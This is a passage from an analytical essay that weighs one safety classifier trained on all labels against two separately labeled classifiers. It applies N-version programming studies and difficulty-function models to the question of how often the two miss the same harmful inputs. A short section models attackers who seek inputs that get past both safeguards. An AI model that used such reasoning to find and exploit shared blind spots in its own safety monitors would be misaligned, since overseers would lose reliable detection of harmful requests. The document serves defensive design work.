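D is the number of labels, f is the floor, and D₀ is the number of labels that takes the probe halfway from guessing to the floor. The curve has no single α, because its steepness changes with the budget. On a task of judging whether factual statements are true, the 72-billion-parameter model had a D₀ of 240 and a floor of about 5.6%. With these values, going from 500 to 1,000 labels cuts the error from 20.0% to 14.2%, an α of 0.5. Going from 5,000 to 10,000 cuts it from 7.6% to 6.6%, an α of 0.2, and beyond 50,000 labels the error barely changes. For the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, D₀ was 8,200 and α never exceeded 0.25. The curves for the tasks on harmful requests, jailbreaks and policy violations have the same form with different constants.

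Converting ranking error to a miss rate can flatten the curve further. Under the bell-curve model, the large model's improvement in ranking error from 5,000 to 10,000 labels would lower its miss rate at a 1% false-positive rate only from 62% to 58%, an α of about 0.1. Easier data also produces a flat curve. On many publicly available safety datasets, the words alone reveal the label, and Wu and Wei found that probes came close to their best performance after 32 labels.

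A classifier trained on half the labels can also be a different type. On a 32-billion-parameter model, a simple probe that reads one token was better below about 9,100 labels, and a larger probe that reads every token and layer was better above that. A developer with 12,000 labels would choose the larger probe for a single classifier, but the simpler probe for two classifiers with 6,000 labels each. Switching types recovers some of the performance lost by halving the labels.

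Someone who favors a single classifier can argue that when the curve is flat, the developer should stop buying labels and pay for a larger base model. Each doubling of model size multiplied the floor by 0.86 in the Qwen2.5 family and by 0.76 in Qwen3.5. This argument is strong if the developer can move money from labels to computing, but it doesn't address how to divide the labels.

### Rare harms and small budgets

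The argument for one classifier is strongest when the labels contain few examples of some harms. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes Hutter's model, in which a classifier handles a feature correctly only if that feature appeared at least once in training. Suppose each feature is a kind of harm. If the k-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to k^−(1+a), the error after D labels eventually falls as D^(−a/(1+a)). The exponent a/(1+a) is 0.5 when a = 1 and always stays below Sha's value of 1. If there are K equally common kinds, *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) gives an error of e^(−D/K), which eventually falls faster than any power law. With 150 kinds, 300 labels would leave an error of 13.5%, and 600 would leave 1.8%.

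Splitting the labels gains nothing in Hutter's model, however common or rare each kind of harm is. Both classifiers miss a kind of harm only if neither half of the labels contains an example of it, which means the full set contains none either. The pair therefore misses the same kinds of harm as one classifier trained on all the labels, and its stricter thresholds make it perform worse. When some kinds are much rarer than others, the two classifiers' misses are also correlated, even if they share no annotators or base model, because the kinds absent from one half are likely to be absent from the other.

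If a classifier needs several examples of each kind of harm, splitting the labels can leave it with too few examples of the rare kinds. If it needs ten examples of a rare harm and random sampling yields an average of 20 in the full set, one classifier trained on all the labels has a 0.5% chance of getting too few. Each half-budget classifier gets only ten on average and falls short 46% of the time, so both fall short 21% of the time. In the experiments of Iqbal and colleagues, a budget of 100 labels left 50 of the 150 intents with no examples, and DeBERTa's error was 78.5%. A developer can check for this problem before training by counting the labeled examples in each category of the harm policy.

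When every category has plentiful examples, the labels themselves give little reason to put them all into one classifier. At α = 0.1, close to the hate-speech result, the break-even correlation was 0.55 even with false positives held at 1%. The remaining case for one classifier rests on the limit on false positives and the possibility that the two classifiers miss the same things.

Cheaper labels would put more developers in this position. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes that N independent versions of a program cost about N times as much as one, and that language models have made programs so cheap to write that people now experiment with many versions. If models do the same for labeling, a given budget will buy more labels and move a developer further along the flat part of the curve, though a rare harm will still need enough real or realistic examples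 to label.

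## The case for paying for a second, separately labeled safeguard

Hatton judged that a redundant system of several ordinary versions reduces the failure rate of a single ordinary program by a larger factor than one state-of-the-art version does. Hatton therefore concluded that a company able to afford several independent versions should build them instead of one excellent version.

Airbus used diverse software in the A320, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), Boeing's reason was that keeping teams apart would restrict the communication between software and system engineers that helps to catch errors in the requirements. Keeping two labeling teams apart creates a similar problem if the annotators can no longer talk freely to the people who wrote the harm policy.

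### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Hatton drew on an experiment from the mid-1980s, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students at two American universities independently write the same program from one specification. The program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson explain in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that every version got different tests so that the screening would not filter out faults shared by several versions. They then ran all 27 versions on a million inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 outputs was wrong.

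Six of the programs never failed, and the average version failed on only about 0.07% of inputs. Shape of Code calculates that if the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed at once. Versions written in different states also failed together. Version 20, from California, failed on all 323 inputs that version 8, from Virginia, failed on, so a pair made of these two would have failed exactly as often as version 8 alone.

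Some of the shared faults were ordinary misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not in limited-precision arithmetic. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused these mistakes.

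Redundancy still reduced failures. Littlewood and colleagues report that the average 2-out-of-3 system, which takes a majority vote among three versions, failed on 37 inputs in a million, 19 times less often than the average single version. Two classifiers under the either-flags rule fail only when both fail. The experiment's counts imply that the average pair of versions combined this way would have failed on 13 inputs in a million, about 54 times less often than a single version.

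These results are consistent with each other because failures were so rare. Dividing the average covariance between two versions by the average variance of one gives a correlation of about 0.02. Versions that failed independently would have failed together so rarely that even this small correlation multiplied the number of joint failures many times over. Rejecting independence in a statistical test is therefore weak evidence about whether the correlation exceeds a break-even value such as 0.45. Individual pairs could be much more correlated than the average, though. Versions 8 and 20 had a correlation of 0.59, the highest possible given their failure rates.

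### What the same effort would have bought

Three versions should be compared with a single version built with triple the effort, which in Sha's function fails a third as often. For the single version to match a 19-fold improvement, its failure rate would have to be inversely proportional to effort raised to the power 2.7, which is steeper than any learning curve in the previous section. This is Hatton's argument in terms of the exponent α. He also expected the advantage of redundancy to grow as versions improve, but Littlewood and colleagues later disputed this.

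The factor of 19 comes from one programming problem, and other experiments produced very different factors. The last column below gives the calculated exponent at which a single version with triple the effort would do as well as the three versions.

| Experiment | Single version fails | Three versions fail | Ratio | Exponent needed to tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight–Leveson, 27 versions | 0.07% | 0.0037% | 19 | 2.7 |
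| NASA, 20 versions | 0.6% | 0.02% | 30 | 3.1 |
| Kelly, 18 versions | 27% | 20% | 1.35 | 0.3 |
| AI coding agents, 48 versions | 0.039% | 0.013% | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The first three rows use failure rates that Knight and Leveson compiled in reply to critics who had blamed their result on careless student programming. Knight and Leveson answered that their versions were more reliable than those in the critics' own experiments, and that the NASA study had also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. They warn that Kelly may have deliberately chosen difficult inputs.

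Kelly's row nevertheless most resembles safety classifiers, because the versions failed so often. If each had failed on 27% of inputs, independently of the others, a majority vote would have lowered the failure rate only to 18%, so most of the shortfall comes from the high failure rate and not from correlation. Two classifiers face the same limit. If each has a miss rate of p, adding the second cannot reduce misses by more than a factor of 1/p on average unless their misses are negatively correlated. For half-budget classifiers that miss 18%, this factor is 5.5, far below the 54-fold gain.

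The last row is a replication with AI programmers, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), in which 23 language models each wrote programs in Pascal, Python and Rust from Knight and Leveson's specification. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the screening. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. Sha's function predicts the same threefold gain from tripling the effort on one program, so Hatton's comparison is a tie here.

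Using different programming languages did little to prevent shared failures. Shape of Code counted coincident failures separately for each language and found between 424 and 426 in each, so almost the same inputs caused failures in all three. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were ambiguous or especially hard. Two labeling teams would also share a specification, the harm policy.

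In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five solutions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When the same model wrote all the solutions, the vote achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Two classifiers built on the same base model may similarly lose part of the benefit of separate labels.

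None of these experiments compared two ways of spending the same budget. Every version got a full share of effort, and Knight and Leveson knew of only one university experiment that compared multiple versions with other uses of the money, such as more testing. A two-version experiment from 1985, built to commercial standards, allows a rough comparison. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the second program masked about 70% of the first one's failures. A single program with twice the effort would match that only if α were at least 1.7. The second program was also less complete than the first, so it should have cost less.

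### Why separate teams miss the same cases

In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee published a model that explains why programs written by people who never communicate can still fail on the same inputs. They treat writing a program as a random draw from all the programs that a given development process could produce. The probability that a program drawn this way fails on input x is θ(x), which they call the difficulty function.

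The model carries over directly to classifiers. Let θ(x) be the probability that a classifier misses harmful case x when a developer hires a team, has it label examples and trains on them. Two classifiers made separately by the same process both miss x with probability θ(x)², because for that particular case their misses are independent. Averaging over all harmful cases gives

joint miss rate = average of θ(x)² = p² + Var(θ)

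where p is the average of θ and Var(θ) is its variance across cases. Separate teams remove every influence of one classifier on the other, yet the variance remains. In terms of the miss correlation, ρ = Var(θ) / (p(1−p)).

Suppose 80% of harmful inputs are easy and 20% are hard. The table varies how much harder the hard ones are but keeps each classifier's overall miss rate at 18%, about the rate of a half-budget classifier in the earlier example.

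| Misses on easy inputs | Misses on hard inputs | Joint miss rate | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 18% | 3.2% | 0 |
| 10% | 50% | 5.8% | 0.17 |
| 5% | 70% | 10.0% | 0.46 |
| 0% | 90% | 16.2% | 0.88 |

The third row is almost exactly the break-even case, since one classifier trained on the whole budget missed 10%. In that row, 78% of the inputs that the first classifier misses are hard, and the second classifier misses 70% of the hard ones. The correlation arises entirely because an input that the first classifier misses is more likely to be hard, and the second classifier also struggles with hard inputs.

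Two versions can both be very reliable and still tend to fail on the same inputs. In a small example by Littlewood and colleagues, a program never fails on 99% of inputs, and its overall failure rate is 0.58%. Because all the failures fall on the remaining 1%, a pair fails at a rate of 0.37%, about 110 times what independence would predict.

Because difficulty always varies in practice, the model implies that some positive correlation will remain between two classifiers produced by the same process, but the model alone doesn't determine its size. Estimating θ(x) for a single input would require dozens of separately made classifiers, which is impractical for a developer deciding whether to build two. The model also describes averages over all the classifiers the process might produce, so a particular pair can do much better or worse.

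### Using two different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's result depends on both versions having the same difficulty function. Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption in 1989. In their model, the teams use different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The two still fail independently on any given input, so both miss x with probability θ_A(x)·θ_B(x), and the average becomes

joint miss rate = p_A · p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

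Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and the pair then does better than two classifiers with independent misses would.

The third row of the table above shows how much this could matter. Suppose a fifth of harmful inputs are hard for each method, and each method misses 70% of those and 5% of the rest. Only the number of inputs that are hard for both methods varies.

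| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Joint miss rate | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.0% | 0.46 |
| Half | 5.8% | 0.17 |
| One fifth | 3.2% | 0 |
| None | 1.6% | −0.11 |

Each classifier misses 18% in every row, so the whole improvement comes from the two classifiers missing different examples. If the second team labels the same kind of examples under the first team's guidelines, the developer stays in or near the top row. To move down the table, the developer has to make the teams differ deliberately, for instance by hiring subject experts instead of general annotators for the second team, or by having it label real traffic instead of synthetic prompts. Littlewood and colleagues call this forced diversity. They add that some difference between teams is always likely, so Eckhardt and Lee's result is best read as the pessimistic limit.

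It is uncertain whether forced diversity can produce a negative covariance outside a toy example. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the Knight–Leveson data. They found a negative one in another experiment, in which researchers had planted errors in programs, but Littlewood and colleagues describe that case as rather contrived.

Choosing method B only because it differs from method A is risky, because if B is much less accurate overall, a pair using both can miss more than a pair using only A. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality guarantees that the mixed pair never misses more than the worse of the two same-method pairs, so mixing cannot hurt when those pairs are equally good. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023), which applies the model to neural networks, lists a similar condition, that neither method should be superior,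 and two others: the design choices should be logically unrelated, and the failures they cause should have different sources.

### Separate or shared test suites

Littlewood and Miller model how two versions are developed, but they don't specifically address what happens when both learn from the same material. Popov and Littlewood (2004) give the closest formal treatment in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*. They consider two programs that are written separately and then debugged, either on one shared test suite, which corresponds to a shared set of labels, or on two suites drawn independently.

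Let ξ(x,t) be the probability that a randomly chosen program still fails on input x after debugging on suite t, and let ζ(x) be the average of ξ(x,t) over all the suites that the testers might have drawn. The derivation has three steps:

1. With a shared suite t, both programs still fail on x with probability ξ(x,t)², because the programmers worked separately and only the suite links them.
2. Nobody knows in advance which suite the testers will draw, so the overall probability is the average of ξ(x,t)² over all suites. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, which gives ζ(x)² + Var_T(ξ(x,T)), where T is the randomly drawn suite.
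3. With separate suites, the second draw has nothing to do with the first, so the probability is ζ(x) times ζ(x), without the variance term.

Averaging over inputs gives the joint failure rate for a shared suite:

p² + Var(ζ) + average over x of Var_T(ξ(x,T))

The first two terms are Eckhardt and Lee's. The third measures how much the chance of failure varies with the choice of test suite. If a shared suite lacks tests of some kind, both programs keep the faults those tests would have caught, whereas two separate suites are less likely to have the same gap. Popov and Littlewood note that the variance for one input can be as high as 0.25, when half of the possible suites remove every failure on that input and the other half remove none.

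In the toy example, classifiers miss 70% of hard inputs on average. Suppose half of the possible label sets contain useful examples of these inputs and the other half contain none. A classifier trained on a set with useful examples misses 40% of hard inputs, and one trained on a set without them misses all of them. Two classifiers trained on separate sets both miss a hard input 49% of the time. If they share one set, they both miss it 58% of the time, which is the average of 16% and 100%. Over all harmful inputs, sharing raises the joint miss rate from 10.0% to 11.8% and the correlation between the classifiers' misses from 0.46 to 0.58.

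### Pooling the labels

That comparison gives each classifier the same number of labels whether the sets are shared or separate, so separate sets use twice as many labels in total. With a fixed budget, a developer could also buy N labels and train both classifiers on all of them.

Popov and Littlewood discuss the same choice for testing two programs. When tests are very expensive to generate and cheap to run, they recommend merging the two suites and running all the tests on both programs. In their model, merging cannot do worse than keeping the suites separate. If a program still fails on an input after being tested with the merged suite, it would also have failed after being tested with either half, so merging leaves no joint failure that separate suites would have removed. The two arrangements tie only if the added tests find nothing new. When tests are cheap to generate and expensive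 to run, which they consider the more realistic situation in software, they favor a separate suite for each program. When both costs matter, their model doesn't determine which arrangement is better.

Labels resemble the first extreme because annotators' time is expensive, while training another classifier on existing labels takes only computing. Popov and Littlewood's reasoning therefore supports two classifiers but not, by itself, two sets of labels. Classifiers trained on the same labels would have to differ in some other way, as Cunningham and colleagues' classifier and probe did.

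In the running example, with α = 0.3, pooling lowers each classifier's miss rate from 18.1% to 15.1%. The separately labeled pair missed 7.7% at a miss correlation of 0.30, and a pooled pair would do better as long as its miss correlation stayed below 0.42.

The proof that merging never hurts does not apply to labels, however, because Popov and Littlewood assume that testers recognize every failure and that programmers fix every fault they find without adding a new one. Annotators make errors, and a classifier retrained on more examples can start to miss inputs it used to catch. Above all, a wrong label in a pooled set teaches both classifiers the same mistake. Popov and Littlewood describe a software counterpart in which a manager gives every team the same incorrect instruction, so every version fails on the affected inputs. They leave detailed modeling of such shared mistakes to later work.

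The main reason to pay for a second labeling team is that it may make different errors from the first. If both teams labeled perfectly, it would usually be better to pool their labels to train one classifier.

Separate teams can still come to share errors through the answers they get to their questions. Popov and Littlewood consider the case where one team finds an ambiguity and the managers send a clarification to every team, which they treat as a small shared test suite. A correct clarification sent to two labeling teams removes misses from both classifiers but makes them somewhat less diverse, while a mistaken one adds the same misses to both.

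A developer could also save labels by running both classifiers on unlabeled traffic, sending annotators only the inputs on which the classifiers disagree, and retraining. This cannot reveal inputs on which both make the same error, such as a harmful request that both pass. Software engineers call the equivalent procedure back-to-back testing. In the worst case that Popov and Littlewood consider, it improves each version of the software without improving the pair at all.

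### Repeating one method or adding another

Two classifiers under the either-flags rule are like two inspectors checking one program for faults, because a fault survives only if both miss it. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the difficulty function to this situation and illustrates it with data on human inspectors.

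The data come from an experiment on railway signaling software. Researchers trained computer science students either to check code by reading it or to test it by running it, and gave them two programs with eight planted faults each. The analysis included 27 checkers and 36 testers. Littlewood and colleagues measured each fault's difficulty for each method by the share of students using that method who missed it. They then calculated what pairs of inspectors would miss.

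| Inspectors | Faults left in program 1 | Faults left in program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One checker and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |

Repeating a method gives diminishing returns. Two checkers would leave 19.4% of the faults in program 2 if they overlooked faults independently, but they leave 25.3%, because a fault that one checker overlooks is probably hard for other checkers to find. A checker and a tester together leave fewer of that program's faults than the 21.7% expected if they overlooked faults independently. One fault escaped 15% of checkers and 94% of testers, while another escaped 81% of checkers and 28% of testers.

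These figures imply miss correlations of 0.24 to 0.34 for two inspectors using the same method, and of 0.02 and −0.15 for a checker and a tester. All are below the break-even value of 0.45, which gives some support for paying for a second team, particularly one that works differently. But the figures come from people looking for sixteen planted faults. Classifiers trained on two teams' labels may have more correlated misses than the teams themselves, since training can give both classifiers the same blind spots.

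The experiment also compares a same-method pair with a mixed pair, but it does not show what one inspector would have found with twice the time. Littlewood and colleagues prove that the mixed pair is better whenever the two same-method pairs are equally good, and that when the same holds for several methods, it is best to spread effort over them as evenly as possible. If one method is clearly better, using it twice can be better than mixing. About a quarter of the planted faults involved the labeling of train routes. Testers found these faults more easily than checkers did. If half of the faults had been of this type, two testers would have missed 19.2% of all faults and a mixed pair 19.4%, calculated from the averages for each type. The best pair therefore depends on which faults are common, even when the methods complement each other.

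### When attackers choose the inputs

Knight and Leveson drew their inputs at random to imitate normal use, and the averages in all these models also assume a fixed mix of inputs. But people who want to get past a safety classifier look for the inputs it handles worst. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that when Littlewood and Strigini extended the theory to security in 2004, the adversary became the common cause of failure.

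In the toy example, an attacker who learns which inputs are hard can send only those. If two classifiers are made by the same method, 49% of the hard inputs get past both. One classifier trained on the whole budget would miss about 39%, if the extra labels reduce its misses on easy and hard inputs in the same proportion. The pair and the single classifier have the same 10% miss rate on the ordinary mix, but the single one is better under attack.

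If the two methods have no hard inputs in common, any type of input that is hard for one gets past the other only 5% of the time, so an attacker succeeds in at most 3.5% of attempts. If they share half of their hard inputs, the joint miss rate on the ordinary mix is still only 5.8%, but an attacker who finds the shared half succeeds 49% of the time, as often as against two classifiers made by the same method. Partial differences between two labeling teams therefore help a developer who expects determined attackers much less than the average miss rate suggests.

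## The view that neither choice wins in general

In their review of the field, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, of City University in London, find clear evidence that diverse versions are more reliable than a single version, but no agreement on how much more. They doubt that several versions will generally beat one version built with the same total effort. That depends on how often the versions fail together, which nobody can yet predict for a new project. They add that their negative conclusions concern what anyone can claim in general, for or against diversity, and not whether diversity works.

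### Does the gain grow as versions improve?

Hatton expected redundancy to help more as individual versions became more reliable. If so, a company that had found it worthwhile to build several versions could keep doing so as its methods improved. In 2000, Littlewood and colleagues checked this against data from two experiments. They divided the average failure rate of single versions by the average failure rate of groups of three that decided by majority vote, and called the result the gain.

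They started with Knight and Leveson's 27 programs and removed the worst ones one by one, to imitate a better development process. The table gives some of their results, in failures per million inputs.

| Worst versions removed | Average single version | Average trio | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 698 | 36.7 | 19 |
| 4 | 191 | 25.8 | 7 |
| 8 | 83 | 4.7 | 18 |
| 10 | 58 | 1.0 | 59 |
| 12 | 31 | 1.3 | 25 |
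| 15 | 17 | 0.18 | 92 |
| 16 | 12 | 0.22 | 54 |

The trend favors Hatton, although the gain fell to 7 before it rose. Removing the best versions instead, to imitate a worse process, lowered the gain from 19 to about 8, but it returned to nearly 16 when only five versions were left.

The high gains near the bottom of the table are based on very few failures. With 12 versions left, a trio failure rate of 0.18 per million implies that two versions failed on the same input only four times. Removing one more version eliminates none of these shared failures, but the gain drops from 92 to 54. After the next removal, no trio fails, so the gain has no finite value.

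The second experiment, which Eckhardt and colleagues published in 1991, had 20 versions, each tested on about 900,000 inputs. The researchers simulated sensor failures, which created six operating conditions. Here they are from least to most reliable, again in failures per million:

| Average single version | Average trio | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 |
| 6,387 | 100 | 64 |
| 472 | 140 | 3.4 |
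| 83 | 17 | 4.9 |
| 73 | 17 | 4.3 |
| 38 | 18 | 2.1 |

This time the gain mostly shrinks as the versions become more reliable. In the last three rows, the single version's failure rate falls by more than half while the trio's hardly changes, so most of the failures that disappeared were ones the versions did not share. Littlewood and colleagues also cite a 1995 simulation in which the dependence between two versions increased as debugging made them more reliable.

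They rightly accept the criticism that neither experiment was designed to study how reliability affects dependence. The first analysis discards programs after seeing which ones failed, and the second keeps the same 20 programs and changes only the conditions they run in. Neither compares a careful development process with a careless one, so the data cannot establish a trend in either direction.

They do show how much the gain can vary for a fixed set of programs. By Sha's function, a single version built with triple the effort would beat the trio where the gain is 2.1, nearly match it at 3.4, and do far worse at 64. Two classifiers under the either-flags rule would do somewhat better than these trios. A trio fails whenever any of its three pairs fails, so its failure rate is between one and three times that of the average pair. In the most reliable condition, where the trio's gain is 2.1,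 the pair's gain is therefore between 2.1 and 6.4.

### Why better versions can gain less

Popov and Strigini (2001), in *The Reliability of Diverse Systems*, explain the conflicting trends with a model of how faults arise. The model has a fixed list of faults that developers might introduce. Fault i is present in a finished version with probability pᵢ, and if present, causes failure on a share qᵢ of inputs. For a classifier, the equivalent of a fault is a blind spot, a kind of harmful input that it misses.

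Two separately built versions both contain fault i with probability pᵢ². Adding up the faults gives

average failure rate of one version = Σ pᵢqᵢ

average failure rate of a pair = Σ pᵢ²qᵢ

If a better process halves every pᵢ, the first sum halves and the second falls to a quarter, so the gain doubles, as Hatton expected. But a process that makes only some faults rarer can raise or lower the gain.

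Suppose ordinary blind spots cover 85% of harmful inputs and stubborn ones cover the other 15%. Two pilot classifiers, trained on few labels, each have a 25% chance of having any given ordinary blind spot and a 90% chance of having any given stubborn one. The table shows what happens under three kinds of improvement.

| Classifiers | Chance of each ordinary blind spot | Chance of each stubborn blind spot | Each misses | Both miss | Gain | ρ |
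|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 25% | 90% | 34.8% | 17.5% | 2.0 | 0.24 |
| Both chances halved | 12.5% | 45% | 17.4% | 4.4% | 4.0 | 0.09 |
| Only stubborn ones reduced | 25% | 25% | 25.0% | 6.3% | 4.0 | 0 |
| Only ordinary ones reduced | 5% | 90% | 17.8% | 12.4% | 1.4 | 0.63 |

In the last row, each classifier is about twice as good as in the pilot, but the pair has improved much less. Training on the extra labels removed misses that the two classifiers seldom shared, but left the misses that nearly every classifier makes.

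Popov and Strigini mostly study a different quantity, the chance that two versions share any fault at all. They prove that the gain measured this way always rises when every fault becomes rarer in the same proportion, and they show that it can fall when only one does. Take two possible faults with probabilities of 10% and 1%. A single version has at least one of them 10.9% of the time, and a pair shares at least one 1.01% of the time, a gain of 10.8. Eliminating the rarer fault makes both systems better but lowers the gain to 10. Cutting the likelier fault to 5% instead raises the gain to 23. (Popov and Strigini's summary puts this rule the other way round, but their formula gives these figures.)

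The model assumes that faults arise independently and that no two faults affect the same input. Popov and Strigini call these assumptions obviously false, though they expect them to cause only small errors when faults are rare. Blind spots are not rare in a classifier that misses a third of harmful inputs, so the table only illustrates how the gain can change.

The model also gives a guarantee that requires only an upper limit on how likely any fault is to be present. If no fault has more than a 10% chance of being present, a pair fails on average at most a tenth as often as a single version. If some blind spots have a 90% chance, the guaranteed reduction in failures is only 10%. A developer who suspects that the harm policy is ambiguous somewhere has reason to expect a blind spot that likely.

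### What a pilot can predict

Training two small classifiers as a pilot and comparing their miss correlation with the break-even value may not settle which choice is better, because the correlation can change as labels are added. In the table, extra labels could lead from the same pilot to two classifiers that each miss about 17.5% and jointly miss 4.4%, or to two with the same individual miss rates that jointly miss 12.4%.

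*Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014) describes the same difficulty in generalizing from the Knight–Leveson experiment. In that experiment, pairs with one version from each university failed 64 times less often than the average version, but 30 times more often than they would have if failures were independent. These ratios cannot both hold for a better development process. If every version became 100 times more reliable, the first ratio would predict that a pair fails on about one in ten million inputs, and the second on about one in a billion. No theory establishes which ratio would hold, or whether either would.

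A developer could predict the pilot classifiers' joint miss rate by assuming that the gain, the correlation or the ratio to independence stays the same as each classifier's miss rate falls to 17.5%. These assumptions give joint miss rates of 8.8%, 6.5% and 4.4% respectively. If the extra labels fix only ordinary blind spots, the true joint miss rate is about 12%, which is higher than all three predictions.

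The break-even value can also change. In the running example (10% for the single classifier, 18.1% for each half-budget one), a pair needs a gain of at least 1.8, so the pilot's 2.0 would pass and the last row's 1.4 would fail. But if extra labels never fix the stubborn blind spots, a single classifier trained on the whole budget would also keep missing at least 13.5% of harmful inputs, unless its looser threshold caught some of them. The pair could then still win despite its high correlation. A developer who extrapolates from a pilot therefore has to predict the learning curve and the correlation together.

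A developer may learn little about their own two classifiers from even an accurate average. Of the 162 pairs of versions Popov and colleagues examined, 36 had positively correlated failures. In another 54, both versions sometimes failed but never on the same input, and in the remaining 72, at least one version never failed.

### Forcing the two versions to differ

If nobody can predict the correlation, a developer can still build two classifiers in a way that limits the harm from a wrong guess. Popov and colleagues compare forced diversity, where the teams must use different methods, with keeping the teams apart and letting each choose its own.

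Suppose that method A is better than method B. A version built with B has probability q of failing more often than the developer can tolerate, and a version built with A has the smaller probability kq, where k is less than 1. In the worst case a pair is no better than its better member, so it is unacceptable whenever both versions are. Requiring one version of each kind gives a risk of kq². If each team instead picks method A with probability a, the risk is (ak + 1 − a)²q². Comparing the two expressions shows that forcing is safer unless

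a > 1/(1 + √k)

Suppose a classifier trained on experts' labels has a 5% chance of missing more than the developer can accept, and one trained on general annotators' labels has a 50% chance. These numbers are made up, and the developer does not know which group is better.

| How the developer chooses the two teams | Worst-case risk that the pair is unacceptable |
|---|---|
| One team of each kind | 2.5% |
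| Each team chosen by coin toss | 7.6% |
| Two teams of general annotators | 25% |
| Two teams of experts | 0.25% |

Leaving the choice open would be safer only if each team had more than a 76% chance of being expert. So forcing a difference is good protection for someone who does not know which method is better.

It is poor protection for someone who does know. Two expert teams have a tenth of a mixed pair's worst-case risk, but they give up the chance that experts and general annotators will miss different things. Popov and colleagues have no theory of how large that chance is, so they leave this case unresolved.

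They also report one measured example, from programs that people wrote in C or Pascal to solve the same mathematical problem. Among programs that failed on at most 1% of inputs, 45 of the 217 in C and 3 of the 29 in Pascal had a fault. When they paired programs without regard to language, 2.3% of the pairs failed on at least one input, compared with 1.6% of the pairs with one program in each language. Mixing languages reduced the failure rate by a factor of 1.4, instead of the 1.8 implied by the worst-case calculation, because faulty programs in the mixed pairs were more likely to fail together.

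Popov, Stankovic and Strigini (2012), in *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'*, tested many such requirements on a large population of programs. Some combinations improved reliability much more than leaving diversity to chance did, but the gains varied considerably across combinations and problems. They conclude that no simple rule such as "the more diversity the better" holds.

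Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, work out when a change is guaranteed not to make the average pair worse. Their results allow for things that affect both teams, such as a deadline or a shared set of test cases, and they need different conditions:

- If both teams work in the same way, replacing a random shared influence with two independent ones of the same kind never hurts. Two labeling teams could each receive their own random sample of traffic, for example. The samples must be of the same size and come from the same source as before, so simply taking something away from both teams does not qualify.
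- If the teams work differently, the same change is safe when the shared influence never helps one team on an input while hindering the other. A deadline usually meets this condition, because more time makes every input easier for both.
- Mixing two methods still cannot hurt when the two same-method pairs are equally good, even if the teams share influences.

It is better to keep a shared influence when it helps one team exactly where it hinders the other. A manager might create such an influence by dividing the harm categories at random and telling each team to label a different half in depth. Salako and Strigini have no comparable rule on whether the teams should talk to each other.

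These conditions don't settle how to spend a fixed budget, because they compare one pair of classifiers with another. The worst-case reasoning of Popov and colleagues comes closer. If a system must have a 90% chance of meeting its target, a single version needs a 90% chance, while two separately built versions need only 68% each, because the chance that both fail is then 0.32², or about 10%. A developer could apply this without knowing the miss correlation, by asking whether a half-budget classifier at its stricter threshold has at least a 68% chance of reaching a miss rate that a full-budget classifier has a 90% chance of reaching. The rule assumes that the two teams succeed or fail independently, but a bad harm policy would spoil both classifiers.

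### How the other two views can answer

Advocates of one classifier argue that a developer shouldn't depend on the correlation between two classifiers' misses, because it is unpredictable. With a single classifier, the developer can track the miss rate as labels are added and stop buying labels when it no longer falls. Joint misses by a pair are rarer than either classifier's own misses, so the same test set gives a less precise estimate of how often they happen. This argument is good when the miss rate is still falling steeply. Once the learning curve is flat, tracking the miss rate mainly shows that more labels for the same classifier would be wasted. A single classifier also leaves the developer exposed if its one labeling team does poor work.

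Advocates of splitting can point out that uncertainty about the size of the gain is not evidence that it is too small. Five years after the reanalysis, van der Meulen and Revilla (2005) still judged that diversity appears to offer more than trying to write one highly reliable program. The reanalyzed data give that judgment some support, despite the dispute over trends. The smallest gain in either table is a factor of 2.1. A single version with triple the effort would match that only if its learning curve had an exponent of about 0.7, and most curves measured for text classifiers are flatter.

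But those gains come from programs that usually failed on far less than 1% of inputs, and half-budget classifiers that miss 18.1% have much less room to gain.

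## How often separately built safeguards miss the same cases

In the running example, two half-budget classifiers beat one full-budget classifier if their miss correlation is below 0.45. No study appears to have measured that correlation for two classifiers that differ only in who labeled their training data. The most comparable measurements come from safeguards that differ in other ways and from language models in general, and several are close to 0.45.

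### Rules and language-model judges

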